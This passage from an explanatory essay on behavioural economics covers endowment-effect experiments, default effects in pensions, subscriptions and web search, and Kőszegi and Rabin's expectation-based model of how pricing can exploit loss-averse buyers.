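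People who dislike giving things up may also avoid becoming traders, so List (2011) tried to create trading experience himself by paying half of his 60 recruits to trade more over six months. The share of the paid group who accepted a swap rose from 10% to more than 50%, while the share in the other group stayed below 25%. List acknowledged that the paid group may have guessed what he hoped to see.

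Ericson and Fuster point out that most people get little practice at selling their possessions. People who regularly buy clothes online may become experts at returning them, but someone who buys a mattress every ten years will not become an expert at returning mattresses. This suggests that sellers benefit more from buyers' attachment when the product is one people rarely buy.

Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler raised a more basic challenge, arguing that the experiments had misled their participants. In 2005 they repeated the mug valuations with anonymous decisions, thorough training and, in most sessions, paid practice. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices disappeared across 74 participants, and buyers offered slightly more than sellers asked. In 2007 they tested swaps. They made it clear that chance had decided who got which item, avoided stressing ownership, and let people choose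 privately on a form. The reluctance to swap mostly or completely disappeared. Plott and Zeiler concluded that people in the earlier studies might have taken the item for a gift, or assumed that the experimenter had given them the better one.

Other researchers disputed that conclusion. Isoni and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned people to the old or the new procedure, paid everyone the same fee for attending, and found no significant gap for mugs under either. They suspected that the gap had closed because the fee made buyers willing to spend more, not because the new procedure cleared up misunderstandings. When Koh and Wong (2011) did not let buyers hold the mug and described selling more clearly as giving it up, they found a large gap again.

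These details make it hard for theorists to isolate the effect of ownership. But a shop can put the product in the customer's hands, call it "yours" and describe a return as giving it up, and it gains from the result whether the cause is loss aversion or a wrong inference about quality.

### Does loss aversion explain it?

Some psychologists think that owning a thing makes people like it more. Morewedge and colleagues (2009) found that people who already had a free mug would pay more for a second one than people without a mug would pay for their first. Loss aversion does not predict this, since neither group was giving up a mug. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007) argued instead that owners value a thing more than buyers do because owners first think of reasons to keep it, while buyers first think of reasons to save their money. When they told people to consider the reasons in the opposite order,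 the difference disappeared. A trial customer could do the same by listing reasons to return the product before reasons to keep it.

Weaver and Frederick (2012) proposed that people mainly dislike bad deals. A mug owner who knows that the shop charges $6 does not want to sell for $3, even if the mug is worth only $3 to them. This explanation fits many of the mug results, but it would make trials much less useful to a seller, because a customer who can return a product for a full refund has no bad deal to avoid.

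Ericson and Fuster still considered loss aversion the leading explanation in 2013, but thought it probably needed several reference points at once, including what people have, what they used to have and what they expect. On that view, a right of return would weaken the effect of possession, but not necessarily eliminate it, by reminding customers that they might not keep the product.

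## What a default is worth: pensions, subscriptions and search engines, 2001 to 2026

A free trial that turns into a paid subscription unless the customer cancels can make money even if the customer never grows attached to the product, because the seller has made paying the default. Some of the best evidence on how much defaults matter comes from American workplace pensions, where employers don't usually set them to make a profit.

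### Automatic enrolment in pensions

In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large US company that changed the default in its 401(k), a pension plan into which employees pay part of their salary. The company had required new employees to sign up, but began enrolling them automatically unless they opted out. In a later summary, Madrian, Choi, Laibson and colleagues reported that fifteen months after the change, participation had risen by 48 percentage points among new employees and by 11 points across the company. Automatic enrolment worked particularly well for young, lower-paid, Black and Hispanic employees, who were the least likely to join an ordinary plan.

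Part of this effect is timing, because many people join eventually. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* includes a graph of participation among employees who had to sign up themselves. About 25% participated in their first month and 80% by their twentieth, so by then automatic enrolment could have raised participation by at most 20 percentage points.

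Employees also change jobs and spend their pensions early. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) took both into account at nine companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared about 62,000 employees who joined in the year after the change with about 56,000 who joined the year before. For each person, they calculated the constant savings rate that would have produced the same balance after withdrawals. The average gain in this rate was 0.6% of pay, or $240 a year for someone earning $40,000. Extrapolating from the first year of contributions, and assuming that 85% of employees accepted the automatic increases, gave a gain of 2.6%, or $1,040 a year.

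Several things reduced the gain. Employees who had to sign up for themselves raised their contributions faster and caught up. In a wider group of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase and 29% the third. Many people left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and leavers cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. Nine companies is a small sample, and the calculation assumes that people behave the same way in every later job. But in a larger set of plans with over two million participants, 40% of departing workers cashed out everything.

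### How strong are defaults elsewhere?

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. When the choice was yes or no, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by 27 percentage points, which is more than the 17-point difference between the two lines that summarise Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaire.

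Results varied widely around the average. The default had a significant positive effect in 46 datasets, no significant effect in ten and a negative effect in two. Effects were larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental ones. They were also larger when people could read the default as a recommendation or see it as what they already had. A seller may therefore make a default more effective by labelling it "recommended" or "your current plan".

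*The Limits of Defaults* found in experiments that defaults mattered more when people had to decide quickly, and had little or no effect when they had longer. But employees have months to change their pension contributions, and many never do. Extra time probably helps only people who are already thinking about the decision.

### Subscriptions that renew automatically

A pension default has to last for decades to work, but a subscription earns the seller money every month the customer fails to cancel. In 2004 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier showed why a seller might design a contract around that failure. The customers in their theory have present bias, meaning they give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. They are also overconfident, expecting to have more self-control later than they will.

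Suppose a customer would pay $15 to avoid the nuisance of cancelling a $10-a-month membership, and counts everything after today at half its value. Cancelling today costs $15. Cancelling next month costs $25, because it adds another $10 payment, but the customer counts that as only $12.50. The customer therefore puts it off, intending to cancel next month, and then makes the same calculation again. Someone without present bias would compare $15 with $25 and cancel today. A seller can profit from present-biased customers by charging little at first and more later, with automatic renewal, because people who expect to cancel in time don't worry much about the later price.

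In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier found that gym members whose contracts renewed automatically delayed cancelling by a substantial time. Harford (2023), in *Netflix and bill*, asked what else people might be paying for without using. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, investigated this question by studying what happened when payment cards were replaced. When a card expires or is lost, the customer usually has to give the seller new details, so doing nothing ends the subscription instead of renewing it.

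Einav and colleagues followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large US services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. In an ordinary month, about 2% of the original subscribers left. In the two months around the time a subscriber's payment card was replaced, about 8% left each month. From these differences, the researchers estimated that subscribers had, on average, an 18% chance of actively deciding whether to keep a subscription in a given month. Estimates for individual services ranged from about 4% to 50%.

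This inattention raised the sellers' revenue by an average of 87% over what they would have earned if every customer had decided afresh each month whether to subscribe. The increase was 14% for one service and 230% for another, whose affected customers stayed for an average of 14.2 months instead of 3.9. If customers delayed because cancelling was troublesome, rather than through inattention, the average increase is 120%. Einav and colleagues thought inattention was probably the more important cause, but called their evidence circumstantial. They estimated that making customers confirm their subscription every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue.

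These estimates cover only people who subscribed, not those who declined because the subscription would renew automatically.

### The newspaper experiment

*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) reports an experiment in which a large European newspaper showed trial offers to about 1.39 million readers who reached its paywall in 2018. The trials lasted two or four weeks and were free or cost €0.99. The newspaper randomly showed readers either a trial that would become a paid subscription unless they cancelled or one that would end unless they renewed. After either kind of trial, the price was €19.99 for the first two months, then €34.99 a month.

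Automatic renewal reduced the number of readers who took out any subscription during the trial period by 35%. Readers who accepted it but no longer wanted the subscription had about an 85% chance of failing to cancel in a given month. The group with automatic renewal therefore spent more days subscribed for several months after the trial, even though fewer of its members had signed up, but this difference had disappeared after about a year. Over the whole period, including the trial, 23% fewer readers in this group ever subscribed.

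Many of the remaining subscribers got little for their money. Among 85 readers who stayed on after a two-week trial with automatic renewal, about half didn't visit the site at all in the next two weeks.

Miller and colleagues estimated from sign-ups and cancellations that 46% of readers were prone to this kind of delay, and that only 8% of those readers failed to foresee it. Other ways of choosing the sample raised the second figure to as much as 17%.

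### What late cancellation earns in a year

A simplified example shows how much depends on that foresight. Suppose 1,000 people would accept a free trial of a $10-a-month service if it ended automatically. Of these, 200 like the service enough to pay for a full year. The other 800 want to leave when the trial ends. Half of them cancel on time, and the other half have an 85% chance of failing to cancel each month. Over 12 months, each late canceller makes this many payments on average:

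0.85 + 0.85² + … + 0.85¹² ≈ 4.86

Each therefore pays about $49 for something they don't want.

| Contract and customers | Accept the trial | Paid by willing customers | Paid by late cancellers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends automatically | 1,000 | $24,000 | $0 | $24,000 |
| Renews automatically, nobody foresees the delay | 1,000 | $24,000 | $19,400 | $43,400 |
| Renews automatically, 92% of late cancellers foresee it and refuse | 632 | $24,000 | $1,600 | $25,600 |
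| The same, and 7% of willing customers also refuse | 618 | $22,300 | $1,600 | $23,900 |

If no customers foresee their delay in cancelling, automatic renewal raises revenue by 81%, close to the average that Einav and colleagues estimated. If 92% of late cancellers refuse the trial, the gain falls to about 7%. The seller still gains because the people who refuse would have paid nothing under the other contract. Automatic renewal loses money only when it also drives away willing customers, each of whom is worth $120 a year, as much as two and a half late cancellers.

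The 7% in the last row comes from the newspaper, where 7% fewer people subscribed at any point in the 20 months after the trial. Readers who seemed likely to use the site heavily were among those who stayed away. Miller and colleagues suggest that some readers resented the offer and thought less of the newspaper for making it.

### When does foresight take the gain back?

In the newspaper experiment, readers' foresight offset most of the newspaper's gain from automatic renewal, but perhaps not all of it. Readers who saw the offer with automatic renewal brought in about 2.5 cents more each, on average revenue of about 29 cents. From the sixteenth month, the difference in cumulative revenue was no longer statistically significant. With four-week trials, revenue per reader was almost identical under automatic renewal and automatic cancellation. Miller and colleagues argue that automatic cancellation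 may be better for the newspaper in the long run, but their revenue figures alone don't show this, because it depends on the value of having more readers, for example to advertisers.

Foresight has this effect only if customers notice the renewal term before they sign up. The newspaper stated its terms in advance, but a seller who hid them would lose fewer customers at the start. Many governments now regulate how sellers disclose renewal and handle cancellation. Customers must also judge realistically how long they will take to cancel, which someone who has already paid for several forgotten subscriptions may do better than a first-time buyer.

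Customers with the foresight to refuse the trial avoid paying $49 for nothing, but they also miss a free trial that they would have accepted if it had ended automatically.

A seller's profit from automatic renewal also depends on its mix of customers. Johnen (2019), in *Automatic-renewal contracts with heterogeneous consumer inertia*, considers a market with both inattentive customers and attentive ones who can avoid a high renewal price. A generous introductory offer attracts both kinds. If the offer is expensive to provide, the seller can lose money on customers who accept it and cancel before renewal.

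A seller who studies only existing customers will probably overestimate what automatic renewal earns. People who expect to put off cancelling tend not to subscribe, and attentive people cancel early, so the remaining subscribers are unusually inert. Miller and colleagues estimate that people who failed to foresee their delay were up to five times as common among those who accepted automatic renewal as in the population. This may explain much of the apparent conflict between the two studies, since the payment-card data show how much sellers earn from subscribers' inertia, while the newspaper experiment shows how many people the contract deters from subscribing.

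### What Google pays to be the default

Google pays browser makers and phone companies to make its search engine the default, and these payments give something close to a market price for a default. According to *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), a US court put the total at $26 billion a year. In August 2024 the court ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly through such payments.

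Defaults had already featured in the US government's case against Microsoft in the 1990s. Network Law Review's *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* describes evidence that the share of Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, rose from 20% to 90% among customers of internet providers that made it the default, and from 20% to 30% among customers of other providers.

The $26 billion doesn't directly measure how many people the default steers, because Google shares revenue even from searches by people who would have chosen it anyway. The payments may also reflect what a rival would offer for the same position.

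Allcott and colleagues tried to separate inattention from real preference in a study of 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google. They asked one group to choose a default search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group switched to Microsoft's Bing, so most of them at least thought they preferred Google. Among Bing users, 14% switched to Google.

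Allcott and colleagues offered a second group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. Nobody reminded them to switch back. Two months later, 46% of the Google users who had accepted were still using Bing. When asked why they had stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

A third group received an offer of payment to use Bing for two weeks and then had to make an active choice. Of the Google users who switched for $10, 33% chose to keep Bing, which inattention can't explain because they had to choose. Most of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected. Google's default position therefore also protects its market share by keeping people from trying other search engines.

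The participants were better educated and richer than average, and the experiment didn't cover phones, where switching may be harder. Within those limits, Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of users were persistently inattentive and that the cost of switching was negligible. Removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality would raise Bing's share of desktop searches from 11% to 24%, though most people would still use Google.

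In 2025 the trial judge barred Google from making exclusive deals but let it keep sharing search revenue with Apple and others. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July that US antitrust enforcers had asked an appeals court to reverse the part of the decision that allowed revenue sharing. The states involved in the case warned that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) describes Google's argument that the court should throw out the monopoly ruling altogether. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, and the appeals were still pending at the start of that month.

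The experiment suggests that the choice of remedy matters a lot to users. Allcott and colleagues estimated that a screen asking new users of Google's Chrome browser to choose a search engine would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise it by 39 points, but would leave users worse off by an average of $73 a year, because many who strongly preferred Google would not switch back. Starting users with Bing and asking them to choose after they had tried it for a while would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

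## Expectations as the reference point: the 2006 model and its multiple plans

Unlike a default, which steers people who do nothing, an expectation can steer people who are paying full attention, because it changes what they feel they lose by choosing differently. In Kőszegi and Rabin's 2006 theory, the reference point is a person's recent beliefs about what they will get. The same person facing the same price can therefore plan either to buy or not to buy, and have good reason to carry out whichever plan they started with.

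### From the status quo to expectations

Expectations and the status quo give different reference points only when people expect a change. Kőszegi and Rabin use the example of someone who misses a concert they had expected to attend. If the reference point were the status quo, this person would feel no worse than someone who never planned to go, since not attending is the status quo for both.

The difference matters most for trade. With η = 1 and λ = 3, the person who owns a lamp worth $20 to them won't sell it for less than $40 if they expect to keep it. But if they expect to sell it for $15, they will. Selling gives them 15, with no gain or loss, while keeping the lamp gives 20 + 20 − 45 = −5, because they gain a lamp they had expected to part with and lose $15 they had expected to receive.

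Merchants who expect to sell their stock therefore feel no loss when they sell it, but they do feel one when a sale falls through. Shoppers feel no loss in paying a price they planned to pay. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that List's experienced card traders swapped so readily because they had come to expect to part with things they had just acquired. But an agent without the endowment effect can still be exploited, since the lamp's owner has just sold it for $5 less than it is worth to them.

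The reference point depends on the beliefs a person held between first focusing on a decision and shortly before the outcome. New information changes beliefs at once but changes the reference point more slowly. Someone who learns five minutes beforehand that a long-expected $100 isn't coming still feels the loss. A seller therefore has to influence buyers' expectations before they decide. If a buyer first thinks about shoes when they see a pair with a price tag, the seller had no earlier expectation to influence.

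There was little direct evidence for this. In a footnote to a 2004 draft, Kőszegi and Rabin mentioned a test at MIT in which having a 90% or a 10% chance of receiving a mug made no significant difference to students' selling prices. They also accepted that expectations can't explain everything, since a Boston winter feels cold to someone leaving a warm flat however much they expected it.

### Plans that a person will carry out

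If expectations affect what people want, people who can predict their own behaviour can only expect to follow plans they will carry out. A person who plans to buy but knows they will back out at the till doesn't expect to buy. A personal equilibrium is a plan that the person will want to carry out once they expect to carry it out.

In symbols, let D be the set of available options, each of which may be a lottery. U(F | G) is the person's average utility when F is what they get and G is what they expected. If the expectation is uncertain, they compare each outcome with everything that they thought might happen, so $50 feels like a gain compared with a possible $0 and a loss compared with a possible $100. When the person knows D in advance, F is a personal equilibrium if

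U(F | F) ≥ U(F′ | F) for every F′ in D.

A preferred personal equilibrium is the personal equilibrium with the highest U(F | F). When the price is uncertain, a plan specifies what to do at each possible price, and the reference point is the whole range of outcomes that the plan would produce.

Sarver (2024), in *Expectations-Based Reference Points*, describes personal equilibrium as a constraint that separates plans a person can follow from plans they can't, without picking the best one. Kőszegi (2009), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, proved that a person who can randomise between options has at least one plan they can follow. *On the existence of personal equilibria* (2025) extends the result to financial markets with several trading dates.

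Kőszegi and Rabin's main example is a pair of shoes worth 1 to the buyer. A price of 1.8 could mean $180 for shoes worth $100. With η = 1 and λ = 3, the buyer's utility is:

| What the buyer expected | Buy at price p | Refuse | Buy at 1.8 | Refuse at 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To buy at p | 1 − p | p − 3 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Not to buy | 2 − 4p | 0 | −5.2 | 0 |

The sums are the same as for the lamp, except that only the buyer's expectation differs, not what they hold. A buyer who expected to buy does so at any price up to 2, and one who didn't refuses at any price above 0.5. The general formulas for these limits are:

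lower limit = (1 + η) ÷ (1 + ηλ) = 0.5

upper limit = (1 + ηλ) ÷ (1 + η) = 2

If the price is certain and lies between the two, buying and not buying are both personal equilibria. At a price of 1.8, someone who expected to buy will buy, because buying gives them a utility of −0.8 and not buying gives −1.2. If they had planned never to buy, their utility would have been 0.

If money lost and gained count equally, the lower limit rises to 1, but the upper limit stays at 2 because it depends on how much it hurts to go without the shoes compared with the pleasure of saving the money.

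### The attachment and comparison effects

Expectations matter in a more graded way when the price is uncertain. Kőszegi and Rabin consider a buyer who expects either a price low enough to accept or one too high to pay, and who then meets an unexpected price in between. Let q be the chance of the low price, a. The buyer expected to get the shoes with probability q, and now faces a price p above a. Buying gives

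(1 − p) + (1 − q)(1 − 3p) − 3q(p − a).

The first term is consumption utility. The second compares buying with the possibility of going home without shoes, and the third compares p with the lower price. Refusing gives q(a − 3), since the buyer saves a but loses the shoes, compared with a purchase they expected with probability q. Setting the two equal gives the most that the buyer will pay:

highest price = 0.5 + 0.5q(1 + a)

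Suppose the low price is zero. As the buyer's expected chance of getting the shoes rises from none to certainty, the most they will pay rises from 0.5 to 1, which is called the attachment effect. Now suppose the buyer was certain to buy. If they expected to pay 1, they will accept a surprise price of up to 1.5, but if they expected to get the shoes free, they will pay no more than 1. This difference is called the comparison effect. A seller would therefore like buyers to feel sure of getting the product without expecting it to be cheap.

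A possible discount can therefore lose a sale. The 2004 draft gives an example, which also works with the numbers used here. If the price is sure to be 1.8, the buyer can plan to buy and carry out that plan. Suppose the shop instead announces that the price is equally likely to be 1.8 or 1.2. A buyer who expected to buy at either price would get −1.7 from paying 1.8 and −1.5 from refusing, because paying 1.8 now feels like a loss compared with paying 1.2. So they can't expect to buy at 1.8. But if they expect to buy only at 1.2, they are less attached to the shoes, and even at that price they get −1.5 from buying and −0.9 from refusing, so the only plan they can carry out is never to buy.

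Uncertainty about the price can also leave the buyer worse off. Suppose the price is equally likely to be zero or one half. The buyer will certainly take free shoes, so they can't plan never to buy. Expecting to get the shoes when they're free makes the buyer attached enough to them to pay up to 0.75, so they also buy at one half. Kőszegi and Rabin show that buying at both prices is the only personal equilibrium for any η and λ, as long as the buyer is loss-averse, and that if λ is high enough, the buyer would be better off if the shoes weren't for sale at all.

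How high does λ have to be? With η = 1, the expected utility of buying at both prices is

0.75 − 0.125(λ − 1).

The 0.75 is the value of the shoes less the average price, and the rest is the net pain of sometimes paying more and sometimes less. With λ = 3 the total is 0.5, so the buyer still does well. The total is negative only when λ is above 7, meaning that losing a dollar hurts more than four times as much as gaining one pleases. The usual estimate is about twice as much. The example shows that an attractive offer can harm someone who fully understands it, but at these prices it would harm few people. A seller who chose the prices would have more scope to do harm, and later research examined random sales that rule out the plan of not buying.

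### Who picks the plan?

Suppose the buyer always picks the best plan they can carry out, which is called the preferred personal equilibrium. At a known price of 1.8, the plan to buy gives −0.8 and the plan not to buy gives 0, so they plan not to buy and follow through. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that whenever the options and outcomes are certain, someone who follows this rule chooses exactly as if they had no loss aversion. They buy the shoes below a price of 1 and refuse above it, so a seller who charges a known price gains nothing from their loss aversion.

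If someone else picks the plan, the seller can charge up to 2. The right to set the expectation is then worth as much as the shoes. According to a footnote in the 2004 draft, it becomes crucial for marketers to get their clients into the "right" equilibrium, in which clients are willing to pay relatively high prices.

This is exploitation even if gain-loss utility counts in full. The buyer who pays 1.8 for something worth 1 feels no gain or loss but ends up with −0.8, when another plan would have given them 0. Nobody needs to have lied about the shoes or the price. The harm was done when the buyer came to expect the purchase, and once they are at the till they are right to pay, because refusing would be worse.

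A salesperson might create that expectation by asking where the customer will wear the shoes and when they would like to collect them. A travel site might have people choose their room and plan each day before they look hard at the price. Employers could do this too. Suppose the effort of a Saturday shift costs an employee the equivalent of $100. If they expected to work it for $60, working gives −40 and staying at home gives 100 − 180 = −80, because losing the pay hurts more than the free day pleases. They would therefore work for $60, while an employee who had expected a free Saturday would want at least $200.

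Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that early posturing in a negotiation could work the same way. A tough opening can change what the other side believes it can get, and therefore what it wants.

### The lowball offer

A car dealer who "throws a lowball" promises a very low price, waits for the customer to get used to the idea of owning the car, and then raises the price. Unlike the shoe seller, the dealer relies on the customer's false belief about the price, because a customer who foresaw the increase would plan for it.

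Sarver's slides give a formula for the highest surprise price a buyer will accept after expecting to buy at a lower one. With η = 1 and λ = 3, that price is the car's value plus half the promised price. Suppose the customer values the car at $20,000 and the dealer finally asks for $26,000. The figures below are in thousands.

| Promised price | Pay $26,000 | Walk away | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
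| $16,000 | 20 − 26 − 30 = −36 | 16 − 60 = −44 | Customer buys |
| $10,000 | 20 − 26 − 48 = −54 | 10 − 60 = −50 | Customer leaves |

The lower promise makes the final price look so much worse that the customer leaves. Kőszegi and Rabin warn that a lowball may backfire like this, though they suppose that car dealers know from experience which combinations work. The formula implies that the dealer should promise a price no lower than needed to make the customer confident of buying.

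The table probably exaggerates what a real dealer could get, because it gives the customer only two options. If another dealer sells the same model for $21,000, the customer can refuse to pay $26,000 and still get a car. How much this helps depends on whether they see the two cars as the same good. Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate this with two brands of premium orange juice. Someone who can barely tell the brands apart should happily swap six ounces of one for eight of the other, but not if the swap feels like losing one good and gaining a different one. A dealer therefore has a reason to get the customer attached to one particular car, with its colour and extras, rather than to the model.

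### Can the agent pick its best plan?

There is a good argument for assuming that buyers can choose their best plan. The buyer who might pay 1.8 knows the price and how they would feel under each plan. They can rank the plans by a single measure and follow the better one, so it would be odd for such a careful planner to settle on paying 1.8 for shoes worth 1. The assumption also gives definite predictions, while personal equilibrium alone allows either buying or not buying at any price from 0.5 to 2 that is known in advance.

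Kőszegi and Rabin later became more cautious about it. In *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (2009), they note that it amounts to assuming that people can form any credible expectation at will, and call it "likely to be too strong" in many circumstances because changing a plan can itself be painful. Nobody is born with correct expectations about every future purchase, so people start with whatever beliefs they have. Someone who already expects to buy the shoes must give them up mentally before they can expect not to buy them.

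Their 2009 model makes it possible to calculate how much this matters. Let γ (gamma) be the weight that a person gives to a change in their future plans, compared with a gain or loss on the day itself. It lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a buyer expects to pay 1.8 next week and stops to reconsider. Dropping the plan now gives γ(1.8 − 3) = −1.2γ, and then 0 next week. Keeping it gives −0.8 next week. They drop the plan only if γ is below two thirds. More generally, they will keep a plan to buy at any price up to

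(1 + 3γ) ÷ (1 + γ).

When γ is 0, this limit is 1, as if the buyer could always pick the best plan. When γ is 1, the limit is 2, and whoever set the expectation has picked the plan. At γ = 0.5 it is about 1.67, so an intermediate value gives the seller much of the possible gain. Kőszegi and Rabin thought it most plausible that γ rises as the day approaches, but said researchers had hardly studied the question.

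Kőszegi gives a different reason for doubt in his paper on anticipation, which covers emotions such as hope and pessimism as well as gains and losses. A person who expects little from life may become too lethargic to study or exercise, which makes the expectation come true, while an optimist has the energy to do both. Each outlook is a personal equilibrium. The pessimist would prefer to be an optimist but may not be able to become one just by deciding to, so Kőszegi didn't assume that people reach their preferred equilibrium.

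Some theorists would avoid the problem by replacing the theory of the reference point. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) still describes Kőszegi and Rabin's model as the most prominent explanation of where the reference point comes from. It proposes a model in which the reference point follows directly from the agent's maximisation problem, so there is no equilibrium of expectations to select.

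It seems safest to treat the preferred plan as the best case for people. The preferred plan is a reasonable assumption for someone who thought about a familiar purchase well in advance, but a poor one for someone who first considered it while talking to the seller.

### Holding to the better plan

Planning early is the easiest defence. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Web Appendix for “Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans”* gives two conditions that justify assuming that a person will follow their preferred plan. The person must have known what choices they might face when they could still change their plans without loss, and they must not want to switch to another credible plan before the day comes. The second condition is usually easy to meet. Someone who has settled on not buying the shoes would get −5.2 from paying 1.8, so a late sales pitch is unlikely to move them. But a blanket plan not to buy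 would also make them refuse the shoes at 0.8, when planning to buy would have left them 0.2 better off. Setting a price limit in advance avoids this, as long as the price is known early.

Sometimes the best plan isn't credible at all, and planning early doesn't help. In one of Kőszegi's examples, a restaurant-goer would most like to surprise themselves with a rich meal:

| | Eat a light meal | Eat a rich meal |
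|---|---|---|
| Expected a light meal | 2 | 3 |
| Expected a rich meal | 0 | 1 |

Someone who expects a light meal and eats one gets a utility of 2. But if they expect a light meal, they will order the rich one, which gives them 3. Because they know this about themselves, they expect the rich meal and get only 1. Their preferences are the same before and during dinner. The plan to eat a light meal fails because their expectation is already fixed when they order, so they ignore how their choice affects it. They would be better off at a restaurant that served only light meals.

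People can solve this by committing in advance. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007) analyses people who commit themselves long before the outcome, so that the choice itself becomes the reference point. They can pick the option with the highest U(F | F), whether or not they would still want it later. Sarver notes that a shopper who fears a price rise may prefer to stay at home, which commits them to not buying. In the example with prices of zero and one half, someone with λ above 7 should stay at home.

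An option that an agent never uses can also protect it. Kőszegi describes an athlete recovering from knee surgery who can train hard, do a mediocre job, or not train at all. Training hard would be best, but the athlete can't credibly plan to do it, because once they expected to train hard, they would slacken. They can't credibly plan on a mediocre effort either, so they don't train. Now suppose the mediocre option is replaced with the option of calling a motivating trainer. The athlete can no longer credibly plan not to train, because if they expected not to, they would call the trainer. Instead, they train hard without calling the trainer. A counterparty can likewise change which plans are credible by adding or removing an option that nobody takes.

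Certainty also helps people keep to a plan. In the 2009 model of saving, people stick to a fixed spending plan because spending more today means a definite loss later, which outweighs the pleasure of the surprise. If income is uncertain, people already expect that they may spend more or less, so deviating feels less like a loss and they may overspend at every level of income.

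## Prices and advertising designed for buyers whose expectations matter, 2004 to 2026

A seller who charges a known price can't profit from the loss aversion of buyers who always follow their preferred plan, but may do better by leaving them unsure what they will pay or get.

Uncertainty about prices doesn't always help the seller. In Kőszegi and Rabin's shoe example, the possible discount lost the sale because even the lower price was too high to tempt anyone who hadn't planned to buy. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2014), in *Regular prices and sales*, found that a monopoly's mix of prices should include some so low that buyers can't plan to refuse them.

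### How random prices can beat a fixed one

The argument is easiest to follow if losing a dollar hurts only as much as gaining one pleases, so that loss aversion applies only to the product. With η = 1 and λ = 3, a buyer who expects to get the product with probability q will pay up to

(1 + q)v

where v is what the product is worth to them. Through the attachment effect, this limit rises from v for someone who doesn't expect to buy to 2v for someone who feels certain of buying.

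Suppose a shop sells a lamp that every buyer values at $20. It announces that the price will be a whole number of dollars from $20 to $39, each with a 5% chance. At $20, buyers will take the lamp even if they hadn't expected to (Heidhues and Kőszegi assume that a buyer who is indifferent buys). Buyers know this, so they expect at least a 5% chance of getting the lamp, which raises the most they will pay to $21. They will then also buy at $21, which raises the chance to at least 10% and the limit to $22. The same step repeats up to $39.

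The only plan that buyers can carry out is to buy at every price, and they pay $29.50 on average. As the shop makes the steps between prices smaller, the prices spread evenly from v to 2v, and the average approaches 1.5v, or $30.

Buyers who understood this would still pay about $30 for a $20 lamp. They would be better off never buying, but they can't plan on that because they know they would buy if the price turned out to be $20. As with the shoes at 1.8, the harm comes from expecting to buy.

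### A regular price with occasional sales

The shop's task is harder if buyers also dislike losing money more than they like gaining it. The lowest price must fall to 0.5v, or $10, to tempt someone who hadn't expected to buy, and the comparison effect also works against the shop. Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that random prices still earn more than a fixed price for any η above 0 and any λ above 1.

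To see why, suppose the shop charges only two prices, $10 on a randomly chosen quarter of days and $26 on the rest.

| Buyer's plan | Average consumption utility | Average gain-loss utility | Total | Can they carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | No, they would buy at $10 |
| Buy only at $10 | 2.50 | −11.25 | −8.75 | Yes |
| Buy at either price | −2.00 | −6.00 | −8.00 | Yes |

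A buyer who plans to wait for the $10 price doesn't know whether they will get the lamp or spend any money. Planning to buy at either price at least guarantees them the lamp. This is the better of the two plans they can carry out, so the shop sells a lamp every day at an average price of $22.

The most profitable mix has many sale prices and one regular price. With η = 1 and λ = 3, the sale prices run from 0.5v to about 0.81v, and the density at each price p is 2 ÷ (v + p). Adding up the density over that range gives a 38% chance of a sale and an average sale price of about 0.65v. Heidhues and Kőszegi put the regular price at about 1.47v, so average revenue is

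0.38 × 0.65v + 0.62 × 1.47v ≈ 1.16v.

The conditions in their proof imply a slightly higher regular price of about 1.56v, which would raise the average to 1.22v.

Each sale price needs only a small probability, just enough that buyers can't refuse the next price up, so the shop uses many different sale prices. The shop makes its money at the regular price, which it keeps fixed. If that price varied, buyers would feel the increases more than the decreases and would pay less on average.

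For the $20 lamp, the sale prices run from $10 to about $16, the regular price is about $29, and the buyer pays about $23 on average. That is $3 more than the lamp is worth, and the buyer loses roughly another $8 in gain-loss utility because the price varies. The shop earns only $3 more than it would from a steady price of $20, so most of the buyer's loss benefits nobody. The shop could profit even if the lamp cost $22 to make and was worth only $20 to every buyer.

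Whether this counts as exploitation depends on the buyer's alternatives. Once in the shop, buyers can't keep to a plan of never buying. But if they could have stayed at home, they had a better option, and the shop has exploited them.

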